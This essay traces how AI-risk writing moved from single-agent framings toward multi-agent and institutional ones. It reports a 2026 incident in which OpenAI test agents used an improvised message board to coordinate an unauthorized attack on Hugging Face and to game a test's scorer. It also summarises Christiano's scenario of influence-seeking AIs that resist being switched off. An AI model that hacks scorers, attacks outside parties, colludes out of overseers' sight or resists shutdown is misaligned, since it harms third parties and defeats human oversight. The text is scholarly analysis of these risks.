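Barasz and colleagues wrote that their theorems did not yet show that sufficiently rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The programs in the theorems exchange their code perfectly and may need impossibly long computations. Critch's 2016 paper partly addresses the computation problem by extending the result to programs with limited resources. A commenter on the announcement by LaVictoire, a co-author, objected that strangers rarely have reliable access to each other's source code. Barasz and colleagues thought governments and corporations might resemble their programs more than individual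 people do, but they did not think it would be straightforward to apply the theorems to them.

They also left groups of three or more as an open problem. Two programs can easily agree to cooperate, but if three must divide a fixed prize by majority vote, any two can agree to leave out the third. This work, along with the reflective oracles that later let agents like AIXI reason about each other, shows that people at MIRI were willing to study several agents. It also supports the more modest claim that the single-agent case was easier.

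### One agent and its operators

MIRI's research agenda nevertheless started from one agent. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. MIRI introduced the document in December 2014 under an earlier title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014).

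The agenda usually refers to "operators" in the plural, but treats them as one principal whose intentions the machine has to learn. Soares and Fallenstein noted that the machine might instead have to learn the values of all humans, or of all sapient creatures. They argued that engineers would need a method for teaching a machine values no matter whose values it had to learn. This is a good reason to start on the method, but a method for learning one person's values may fail for a group. If the operators disagreed as the three directors did about plans A, B and C, there would be no consistent ranking for the machine to learn.

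Soares and Fallenstein gave four reasons for their choice of problems:

- Researchers could make progress on them immediately, without knowing what future AI would look like.
- Few other people were working on them. They left out methods for proving that software works as intended, which are essential but already had an active research community.
- Solving them would help in building aligned systems in particular, and not only in building more intelligent ones.
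- Nobody could safely leave them to an AI. A machine with an incentive to deceive its programmers should not design the safeguards against deception.

Soares and Fallenstein did not claim that the mathematics required one agent, and none of these reasons is about the number of agents. The first favours a single agent indirectly, because that case is easier. The second might too, because economists already studied competition among many agents, but they didn't make that argument. Researchers kept starting with the single-agent case after the agenda ended, and Critch later offered his own explanation.

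Soares and Fallenstein did consider more than one agent in their section on decision theory. They described a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. If it reasons only about what its action can physically cause, it will defect, although the copy is bound to do the same and both would do better by cooperating. They cited the work of Barasz and colleagues as a promising approach. In a footnote they accepted that this was a multi-agent problem and could be called game theory, but they still wanted a single procedure that would identify the best action for one agent in every situation, whether or not other agents were involved.

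Another part of the agenda concerns an agent that designs a smarter successor. The designer can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, because if it could predict them all, the successor would not be smarter. The problem involves two agents, but they don't bargain, because the aim is for the successor to carry on the designer's goals.

Soares and Fallenstein devoted one paragraph to the power people would hold over a superintelligence. They warned that giving its operators total control would create "a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions" by concentrating power in a few hands. They wrote that designers should make such a machine serve other people's common interest too, but largely set these questions aside as philosophical. They recognized Hibbard's problem but did not include it in their research programme.

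### Moloch and the gardener

The most popular many-agent argument from these circles was a blog essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014). He used the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice for the pressure that makes competitors destroy things they all value, and called such a situation a multipolar trap. It begins when a competitor finds that it can do better by sacrificing something, such as leisure or honesty. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others have to copy them or disappear. In the end nobody has an advantage, and everyone has lost what they sacrificed. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* lists arms races, corruption and politicians' campaign tactics among his examples.

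This is the prisoner's dilemma with many players and some natural selection. The trap can arise even when every competitor has ordinary goals, and a competitor who understands it still can't escape alone.

But Alexander's remedy was a single agent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Alexander's line that "the opposite of a trap is a garden". He also quotes Alexander's conclusion that only a gardener who rules the whole universe and optimizes for human values can protect those values permanently. Carlsmith interprets this as a call for Bostrom's singleton. In an earlier passage that Carlsmith quotes, Alexander admits that central control risks producing another Stalin, while freedom from it leaves everyone caught in traps.

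Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the essay seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that people who are only 95% selfish might escape. That depends on the payoffs. If each manager in the automation game adds 5% of the rival's payoff to their own, a manager whose rival keeps its supervisors gets 4.05 from automating and 3.15 from keeping supervisors as well. Cooperation would become the better choice only if managers gave the rival's payoff more than half as much weight as their own.

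Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote in *Moloch* that the institute might start a research project on the idea under a more respectable name, and he asked for suggestions. He already had doubts. In Alexander's example, coffee growers can use a pesticide that makes their customers ill, because the customers don't know about it. Armstrong answered that journalists could easily publicize the story and that better technology would give customers more information. He also thought elections reward some substance as well as appearance. These are sensible objections to the claim that competition must destroy everything else, but they don't show how bad the results of competition will usually be.

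The essay did reach FHI's policy work. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn discussed global coordination failures as a distinct danger. They cited the race model for the risk that developers would neglect safety, and Alexander for the risk that evolutionary pressure would push development in bad directions. For instance, countries that protected digital workers might lose business to countries that didn't. Their suggestions included stronger international institutions, but also paths that would give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilize the world if necessary. They used Alexander's idea as a reason to worry about coordination but didn't add a variable to the race model, and one of their proposed remedies again reduced many agents to one.

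### Yudkowsky on broken institutions

In 2017 Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, his own account of institutional failure. In it, he generalizes the economic idea of an efficient market, in which outsiders can rarely find an easy profit that professionals have missed, to predict where a society will fail to achieve something most of its members want. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he asks whether an amateur who reads economics blogs could be confident that the Bank of Japan was making a serious mistake.

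He divided the causes of such failures into three groups. Sometimes the people who make a decision gain little by making it well, which would apply to central bankers who lose nothing personally when the economy suffers. Sometimes they can't get reliable information from those who have it. And sometimes everyone is stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium. Yudkowsky illustrated the third cause with venture capital, which he used as a simpler version of politics. Suppose a start-up needs several rounds of funding, and each investor believes that later investors will only back founders from famous universities. Each investor is then right to reject all other founders, even if every investor knows that those founders would do just as well. Voters likewise avoid a good candidate when they expect other voters to do so.

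The book shows that by 2017 Yudkowsky had tools for analysing institutions and used them with some enthusiasm. But it is mainly about when to trust society's judgement over one's own, and he did not use the tools to model how AI companies or their regulators would behave. His views on AI kept their earlier structure. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's later proposal for a "pivotal act", in which somebody uses a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The proposal assumes that institutions will fail and relies on one actor to make that failure harmless.

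### Players, payoffs and rules

A critic could reply that game theory also leaves out institutions. A game needs players, strategies and payoffs before anyone can solve it, and in real life institutions largely determine all three. The race model does not explain why there are two teams rather than one, why the winner takes everything, or why the teams dislike each other.

In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, a reader asked Armstrong about adding a parameter for a government regulator. That addition helps to test the objection. Suppose a regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.9 in the earlier case of two hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability. Both would choose exactly 0.9, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%. If the rule applied to only one team, because the other was in a different country, the unregulated team would choose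 about 0.75 and the risk would be about 20%. Regulating one team would still help, because its rival wouldn't have to cut safety as much to win.

So the theory can show what a regulator would achieve once a theorist adds one to the model. But the calculation assumes that the regulator can measure safety and will enforce the rule against a team that might be about to build the most valuable technology in history. The theorist could make the regulator a player too, one that wants to protect its budget and please politicians. The politicians would then need payoffs of their own, and so would the voters and donors they answer to. At some point the theorist has to take the remaining rules as given.

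The objection is therefore right that a model with many agents can leave out institutions as completely as a model with one. It is a weaker objection to the mathematics, because every model takes something as given and the modeller chooses what. Armstrong and colleagues treated some institutional facts as changeable. They recommended merging teams, which lowers n, and building trust between nations, which lowers e. But they didn't model who would arrange the merger or why the nations would agree to it.

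## Many-agent research and incidents, 2018 to 2026

The race model includes several developers, but only one AI matters in it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, was also at FHI, and he doubted that advanced AI would take the form of a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of advanced AI usually modeled it as a rational agent with a utility function, an idealization that theorists first developed for human decision-makers. He started instead from how engineers produce AI systems and what people use them for.

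### AI as a collection of services

For a workshop in Puerto Rico that January, Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, boiled the argument down to a few steps:

1. AI systems come from research and development.
2. They perform tasks, such as translation, so they provide services.
3. In future they will be able to automate human tasks, and more.
4. Research and development consists of tasks too, so AI can automate it.
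5. Automated research produces better AI, which speeds up the research.
6. The eventual result is a comprehensive set of AI services, which includes the service of developing new ones.

In the fifth step, Good's intelligence explosion happens without his ultraintelligent machine. Improvement is spread across many tools and laboratories, and no program has to rewrite itself or pursue anything beyond its own task. Agents can still exist, but as one kind of product among others.

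Drexler also used utility theory against the single-agent picture, pointing out that even trivial agents can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A translation program that always ranks the more accurate of two translations higher is rational in this sense, but it has no use for resources such as a power station. He added that a system composed of rational agents need not maximize any utility function, as the example of the three directors with circular majorities shows.

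Drexler did not think AI services would be inherently safe. They could empower people with bad intentions, supply addictive products, or help somebody build the dangerous agent they were supposed to make unnecessary. His boldest claim was that such general agents offer no compelling value, because services can do the same work. But a customer who just wants to be richer might well prefer a machine that pursues money without supervision. Developers have also found a market for AI that works alone for long periods. In a 2026 report on a security incident, OpenAI called such persistence crucial for solving complex tasks. Looking back after four years in a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler thought his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had turned out very differently from what he had expected.

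### Christiano's two failures

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano also rejected the image of one AI surprising its makers and seizing the world, but he still worried about misaligned goals. His account of failure has two parts.

The first part is about measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap between easily measured goals and other goals. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces would reduce complaints instead of crime. People would correct the measures until the corrections became too complicated for them and had to come from trial and error as well. A state that slowed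 down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

The second part is about what training might select. Developers search through huge numbers of possible policies, meaning ways for a system to behave, and keep those that perform well. A policy that seeks influence will perform well too, because good performance is how a system gains influence. Such systems would behave usefully as long as doing so gained them influence. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause a few of them to fail, and the failures might spread until nobody could recover control. No single machine has to plan this, because each system only has to respond to a change in its own incentives.

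Christiano wrote that the concern is the same whether the reasoning happens in one computer or in "a whole economy of interacting agents". He thought that a distributed world just gives influence-seekers more opportunities, and that if progress were fast enough, much the same failure would happen inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. So for him, as for Hanson and Yudkowsky, the number of agents depended on the speed of progress, while the choice of which policies to reward mattered either way.

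He made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees and said this would create "some collective system much more powerful than humans". The employees could stop people from reversing the decision. They wouldn't have to agree about much else, since workers with many conflicting goals might all object to being switched off.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

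Christiano's first story is hard to classify as an accident or as misuse, because the systems do what their owners reward and the owners intend no harm. A month earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these two usual categories were incomplete. They added a structural perspective, which asks how a technology changes the situation in which people and organizations make decisions. They borrowed the contrast between structure and agency from social science. A technology might, for instance, create new opportunities for private gain at public expense, or make a competition seem winner-take-all. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gave an example from nuclear deterrence in its summary, where AI that helps one country track another's missiles could destabilize relations between them even if it works perfectly and neither country wants a war.

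Structure can also affect how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that braking too often would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. An investigation of the car alone would find the disabled brake but miss the competitive pressure that might lead other firms to disable theirs.

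*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to fix a weakness in the category. Nearly every accident has some structural causes, so "structural risk" has vague boundaries if it means any risk in which such causes are especially important. It is more useful to ask how structural causes contribute to any given risk than to treat structural risk as a third category. The post also identifies one of its ideas with Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes.

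### One or many on each side

Critch and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger had already tried to make the number of agents explicit. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), usually shortened to ARCHES, they treated the use of AI as delegation from people to machines and asked how many there were on each side. The four possibilities, with simple examples, are:

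| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or body** | A programmer instructs one assistant | A firm runs a fleet of trading programs |
| **Several people or bodies** | A parliament shares one adviser | Rival firms each deploy their own systems |

Bostrom's paperclip machine involves one person delegating to one AI system, Good's machine under the United Nations involves several people delegating to one system, and Critch's production web involves several people delegating to several systems. For each arrangement, Critch and Krueger divided delegation into three problems: whether people can understand the system, instruct it and control it. When several people are involved, "control" needs further explanation, because one person may gain control at another's expense.

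Critch and Krueger thought researchers should prepare early for many people delegating to many AI systems. Once one person can delegate reliably to one machine, other people will want to do the same, and the world may soon contain many such pairs with no agreed way of dealing with one another. There is still good reason for some people to work on the one-to-one problem, since a treaty between firms would achieve little if neither could control its own AI. But that doesn't mean the other three problems can wait, especially if they would arise soon after the first is solved.

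Later that year, Allan Dafoe and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, proposed a research field for the same gap in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They observed that AI's famous successes in games had mostly come in contests such as chess, Go and poker, whereas in most dealings between people both sides can gain. They named four abilities that agents need in order to cooperate:

- understanding what others believe, want and are likely to do;
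- communicating, even with parties who have reasons to mislead;
- making commitments, so that promises and threats are credible;
- building institutions, such as rules and conventions that reward cooperation.

In the earlier game between two firms, each firm understands the other's position perfectly, but both still automate because neither can commit to keeping its supervisors. Better understanding alone would therefore not help them. Dafoe and colleagues also acknowledged that skill at cooperation can do harm, since it can help a cartel fix prices or machines act together against people.

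### What researchers thought likely

By then the single-machine takeover was one scenario among several. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance. Seventy-five replied, a response rate of 56%. The results, which they published in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, concerned five scenarios, plus a category for anything else:

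- One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- Several AIs that have learned to seek influence fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's second story.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure and people permanently lose influence, as in his first.
- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between people.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

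The organizers asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. The organizers concluded that the less familiar scenarios deserved more detailed study.

The survey's respondents had chosen to work on the subject, so it is useful evidence of what this group believed, but not of which problems they worked on. A researcher might think war is the most likely cause of disaster and still study how to train one model, because their skills are in that area.

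### Groups as a subject of their own

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and a large group of co-authors sorted the ways in which a group of AI agents can fail. The report came from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in Dafoe's new field. Its three categories depend on what the agents want:

- Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but don't manage to act together, like two cars that swerve in the same direction.
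- Conflict happens when their goals differ and they fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both.
- Collusion happens when agents cooperate although people need them to compete or to check each other.

Hammond and colleagues also listed seven risk factors, including commitment problems, selection pressures and "emergent agency", in which a group of agents shows goals or abilities that no member has. Drexler had left the question of what conditions would prevent such behaviour for further study.

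Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent. One might find documents, another analyse figures and a third write software, and a fourth might hire the other three. Testing each agent separately would then miss what the group can do. They proposed keeping agents in controlled markets with reputations, auditable records and human oversight, an arrangement that resembles Omohundro's society of machines under a constitution. As with Hanson's property rights, much depends on who enforces the rules. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment appeared in the same year.

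### Counting the research

Tomašev and colleagues thought safety researchers had mostly tried to protect individual systems. The best-known count of safety papers supports this view, at least for companies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams looked for all the relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, found 80, and sorted them by approach. Multi-agent safety was one of three areas that had few or no papers and that they did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study. They thought progress in these areas might be slow without support from governments, charities or universities.

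The method probably makes the shortage look worse than it was. Delaney and colleagues counted research that would make large-scale misuse or accidents less likely, the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had found incomplete, so a DeepMind paper on how agents learn to share a resource might not qualify. The count also leaves out unpublished work and university research, including work on distributed AI. It is good evidence that company safety teams concentrated on single models, but not that computer scientists in general ignored groups of agents.

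One sign of change since then is that the *Shallow review of technical AI safety* for 2025, an annual list of research programmes, gave those that begin with several agents their own heading. The heading doesn't show how many people work on these programmes or how much funding they have, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count with the same method.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally produced a large group of cooperating agents. It had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent was a separate run of a model, with its own task and isolated computing environment. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for other ways to get a passing score. Some of them discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software service.

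OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, and they reported on six days of work at the company in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most apparently did so to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and get it to accept answers they had not earned.

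The agents organized themselves quickly. They set up personal mailboxes, announced who was responsible for which job and agreed on words for vetoing or delaying an action. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had at some point received work that originated with it. Together, the agents also reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. But they never found a general way to fool the scorer during those days. Their attempts were unnecessary, because the scorer did not check how they had obtained their answers, although they believed it would.

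The investigators had over a thousand very long records to examine, so they delegated much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warned that these copies made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about, and may have exaggerated how well coordinated the agents were.

### One system, copies or a group?

The first descriptions of the attack mostly referred to models or a single agent. In its notice of 21 July and the updates that followed, OpenAI (2026) wrote of "the models". A week later, Fortune (2026) paraphrased a Hugging Face employee as saying that "the agent" had been mapping out what it could do. He had seen the attack from outside, where 700 agents may look much like one persistent intruder.

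By late August investigators were using three different units: the run for counting actions, the model for tracing their origin in training, and the collective for describing the threat. Wijk and colleagues counted runs. They were at first unsure whether each name on the board belonged to one consistent agent, but became more confident once they could trace almost every message to its writer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the incident primarily to one internal research model, which Wijk and colleagues estimate powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI's technical report called the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorization.

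Judged by their preferences, the 700 agents had much in common but were not a single agent. They often understood messages that looked too short to make sense, perhaps because the writer was a copy of the reader. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some time before the attack, over 90% soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents free-riding on the group's work.

Yet the agents also had separate interests and sometimes clashed. One complained that another had overwritten its work despite a request to wait. One judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. A reader of the LessWrong version of the investigation asked for the name of the agent that refused, so that people could honour it. That request makes sense only if a single run can deserve credit that its copies do not.

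The clearest evidence of separate interests comes from experiments that could ruin an agent's own chance of passing. Some agents tried to recruit volunteers from among those with little time left. One candidate, which still had a large budget, hesitated, then wrote in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Volunteering need not have taken much generosity. If an agent has a 2% chance of passing, it might give up that chance for an experiment that raises the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, which adds three expected passes. Even if it values each of their passes at just 1% of its own, it gains 0.03 and loses 0.02, so it volunteers. If its own chance were 50%, it would have to value each of theirs at more than one sixth of its own. The recruiters therefore had good reason to approach agents with little to lose, and their success is only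 weak evidence that the agents shared one goal.

Drexler argued in 2019 that collusion among very capable AI systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt, especially if the systems differed from one another. Nearly all the systems in this incident were copies of one model, so it doesn't refute him. But it suggests that a company that relies on AI systems to check each other should not use copies of the same model.

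### Training and the company

OpenAI traced the cooperation to training. It had taught its models to divide up work by starting helper agents and exchanging messages with them through an official tool. In rare cases, agents in training also improvised other channels, and because this sometimes helped them succeed, training reinforced it. This explanation concerns one model, and it suggests rewarding that model differently, a remedy that would fit easily into single-agent research.

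But removing particular agents and messages had not been enough to stop the communication. Agents had created a message board in May. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the shared service, which erased the messages left there. New agents started communicating again within two days. This resembles Critch's robust process, since the communication returned even though the participants had changed. The example is imperfect because most of the new participants ran a model that had trained while an earlier board existed.

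People at OpenAI also had chances to intervene. On 27 June an automated alert led staff to the test and its improvised message board, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. According to OpenAI, the message board's existence and importance were not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. The tests resumed on 7 July. The company has since promised clearer rules about who can stop an experiment, and it now requires staff to report unauthorized coordination between agents to someone more senior.

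These decisions received less independent scrutiny than the agents did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had wanted such inquiries to examine whether copies of a model had colluded, and Wijk and colleagues were able to do so. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or how the company had handled the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, and the company could remove non-public information before publication. One critic on LessWrong wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and thought legislators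 should consider requiring this after any sufficiently serious incident.

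## Methodological individualism and harms that no agent intends

After the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues counted single runs of a model, while OpenAI's technical report described a collective. Social scientists have argued for more than a century over a similar choice, whether to explain a strike or a market crash by what individuals did or by something about the group. Methodological individualism is the doctrine that we should explain social events by the actions and reasons of individuals. Like rational-agent theory, it starts with individuals who act for reasons, so it might seem to explain why writers on AI danger paid so little attention to institutions.

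### From Schumpeter to Elster

The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the term "methodological individualism" in German in 1908 to distinguish a method in economics from individualism as a political position. The sociologist Max Weber worked out the doctrine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Weber accepted talk of states and corporations making plans, but he wanted sociologists to treat such bodies as the results of what particular people do. He thought that we can understand an action by grasping its motive, and that only individuals have motives. He also found it convenient to model people as rational and treat emotion as a deviation from the model.

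In the 1940s the economist Friedrich Hayek used the doctrine to explain order that nobody planned. His example was how a path forms in the woods. A walker takes the easiest way through the undergrowth and tramples it a little, which makes the same way slightly easier for the next walker. In time a path forms, although nobody set out to make one.

The philosopher Karl Popper, quoted in *Individualism Methodological*, wanted us always to understand social phenomena as the result of people's decisions and actions. But he denied that understanding motives gives social science a method of its own, so he gave up Weber's reason for stopping at the individual. His former student J. W. N. Watkins called explanations that reach individuals "rock-bottom" and called those that stop earlier, such as a link between inflation and unemployment, "half-way". A half-way explanation can be true and useful, so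 it isn't obvious why a social scientist must always go further.

Game theory revived the doctrine in the 1980s. Some Marxists had claimed that capitalists keep a reserve of unemployed people to hold wages down. The political theorist Jon Elster asked why any single capitalist would do so, since a firm that stops hiring gives up profit while its rivals get most of the benefit of low wages. He complained that such explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor". The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that a Marxist could complete the explanation by identifying either somebody's intention or a selection process that favours whatever serves the purpose.

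The doctrine has a strong form and a weak one, which *Methodological individualism* (2008) compares with positions on the mind and the brain. In the strong form, every theory about social things must reduce to statements about individuals. The weak form requires only supervenience, meaning that two societies can differ in their social facts only if they also differ in some fact about individuals. Few people would deny the weak form, but it allows a historian to write about parliaments without mentioning any voter's reasons.

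### A bank run in Coleman's diagram

The sociologist James Coleman made the strong form easier to apply with a diagram in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). Social conditions are at the top left and a social outcome is at the top right, joined by an arrow that represents the connection to be explained. The explanation runs down from the social conditions to individuals' beliefs and wishes, across to their actions, and up to the outcome.

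A bank run shows how this works. Suppose 100 customers have each deposited $1,000 in a bank without deposit insurance. The bank has $30,000 in cash, plus loans that will bring in $80,000 if it waits for the borrowers to repay, so it can cover all its deposits. If it has to sell the loans in a hurry, it gets only half their value.

1. From conditions to individuals: a false rumour spreads, a queue forms outside the bank, and each customer starts to expect the others to withdraw.
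2. From individuals to actions: if no more than 40 customers withdraw, the bank can pay them and still repay everyone who waits. If 70 or more do, nothing will be left for the rest. A customer who expects everyone else to withdraw therefore joins the queue.
3. From actions to the outcome: all 100 ask for their money. The bank sells its loans for $40,000, pays the first 70 customers and closes.

Nobody wanted the bank to fail. If the same customers had expected no run, they would have left their money in the bank, and that would also have been a Nash equilibrium. Deposit insurance stops the run at the second step, because an insured customer can safely wait whatever the others do. The third step depends on facts outside the customers' minds, such as the price of loans in a hurried sale and the rule that the bank pays people in the order they arrive.

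### Social terms, social variables and group agents

The sociologist Steven Lukes objected in 1968 that individualists tacitly include society in their descriptions of individuals. A "customer" can "withdraw a deposit" only where there are banks, money and laws. If we describe her without such terms, for example by the state of her brain, we can no longer explain why she is standing in a queue. Individualists can answer that earlier people created banks by their own actions. They can add, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that Weber never assumed people whose minds formed outside society. That assumption belongs to atomism, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes expressed by imagining men who spring up from the earth like mushrooms. This clears Weber of atomism, but the founders of the first banks lived under institutions too, so explaining institutions by the actions of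 earlier people never leads back to people who had none.

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1994 that the standard model of a competitive market, which people regard as purely individualist, contains a social variable, the price. Every buyer and seller takes the price as given, and none of them sets it. An individualist can reply that everyone's choices jointly determine the price, which then guides their next choices, so it is an outcome in one round of Coleman's diagram and a condition in the next. This is a good reply, but an individualist who gives it accepts that the explanation has to mention something besides individuals.

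The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit went further in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that some groups are agents themselves. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three managers will replace a department with software only if the software is reliable and also saves money:

| | Is it reliable? | Does it save money? | Replace the department? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
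| **Manager 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Manager 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Unlike the directors with circular preferences, these managers disagree about facts. They can make the group consistent by voting only on the two reasons and letting those votes determine the decision. The software then replaces the department even though two of the three managers think it should not. The committee's earlier judgements are therefore a better guide to what it will decide than each manager's opinion about the department.

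Individualists reply that people still cast every vote and chose the procedure. List and Pettit agree, since their group agents consist of nothing but people and the relations between them. So the dispute is about which description explains more. In 2013, List and the political scientist Kai Spiekermann proposed favouring a group-level explanation when a social pattern would persist despite many different changes in what individuals do. Their example is the claim that democracies do not fight each other, which could hold under many constitutions and leaders.

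Critch made nearly the same claim about his production web, which ends badly whichever firms and managers carry out the steps. List and Spiekermann's test shows that such an explanation can be legitimate, but it needs evidence that the outcome would stay the same if the details changed. Critch did not provide that evidence, since he varied the details of a story and kept its ending.

### A doctrine about many people

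Bostrom's paperclip story has only the middle step of Coleman's diagram, in which an agent's goal and beliefs lead to its actions. There are no other agents' actions to combine with the machine's, so its actions are the outcome, and that outcome is exactly what it intended. Hayek, Elster and Coleman cared mostly about the step from actions to outcomes, because that is where people's actions combine to produce results that none of them wanted.

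Researchers who applied methodological individualism strictly to AI would therefore have looked at institutions early. They would have asked what reason each laboratory has to hurry, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did in their model of a race, and what each firm gains from a cheaper worker, as Hanson did. They would also have been wary of treating a machine's "operators" as one principal, which MIRI's agenda usually did.

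The doctrine may still have influenced which explanations people preferred. After Elster, many readers treated individualism and rational choice theory as the same thing, although a person can accept the first and reject the second. Such readers might distrust any talk of what "capital" or "the system" wants. Muehlhauser's remark that corporations consist of people, and so inherit human limits, fits that background, but one remark is weak evidence. Methodological individualism describes an agent in a similar way to the single-agent framing, but it can't explain why that framing has only one agent, because a distrust of grand social theory would not lead anyone to imagine a single machine.

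### Three systems that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a harm with no culprit, which makes it a test case for both kinds of explanation. Kulveit and colleagues trace how the economy, culture and the state could each stop depending on people, a dependence that now keeps them in check, without any coordination among AI systems.

In the economy, machines first replace workers and then the people who decide what to buy, build and fund. A manager who insists on human judgement pays more for slower decisions, so firms that leave decisions to machines grow faster. Eventually, most people have no wages and little say in what the economy produces.

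Culture's dependence on humans has also restrained it. A belief that left its followers unable to work or raise children tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems produce most writing, art, conversation and companionship, an idea can spread even if it doesn't help people stay fed or sane.

States have needed people as taxpayers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs them with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and depend less on their citizens' consent. Politicians might keep their formal powers while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, then draft and carry out those laws.

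People might try to use one system to repair another, for instance by voting for a tax on automation. But firms that profit from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion. If they succeed, friendlier laws and attitudes lead to more automation, which earns the firms more money and makes the next tax harder to pass. Each outcome in Coleman's diagram becomes a starting condition for the next round.

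Elster would ask who intends to push people aside. Nobody needs to intend it, because the argument relies on selection, one of the two ways Cohen had suggested for filling the gap. *Position*, a version of the argument for a machine-learning conference, says that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their places to those who do not. Managers and officials can all act for ordinary reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore compatible with methodological individualism, even though it describes whole systems.

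Researchers who classify AI risks have started to treat gradual loss of control separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single agent or defining event behind it. According to the paper, much of the work of managing this risk is likely to come after AI is widely used, such as making sure that people without jobs can meet their basic needs.

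### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of their scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power.

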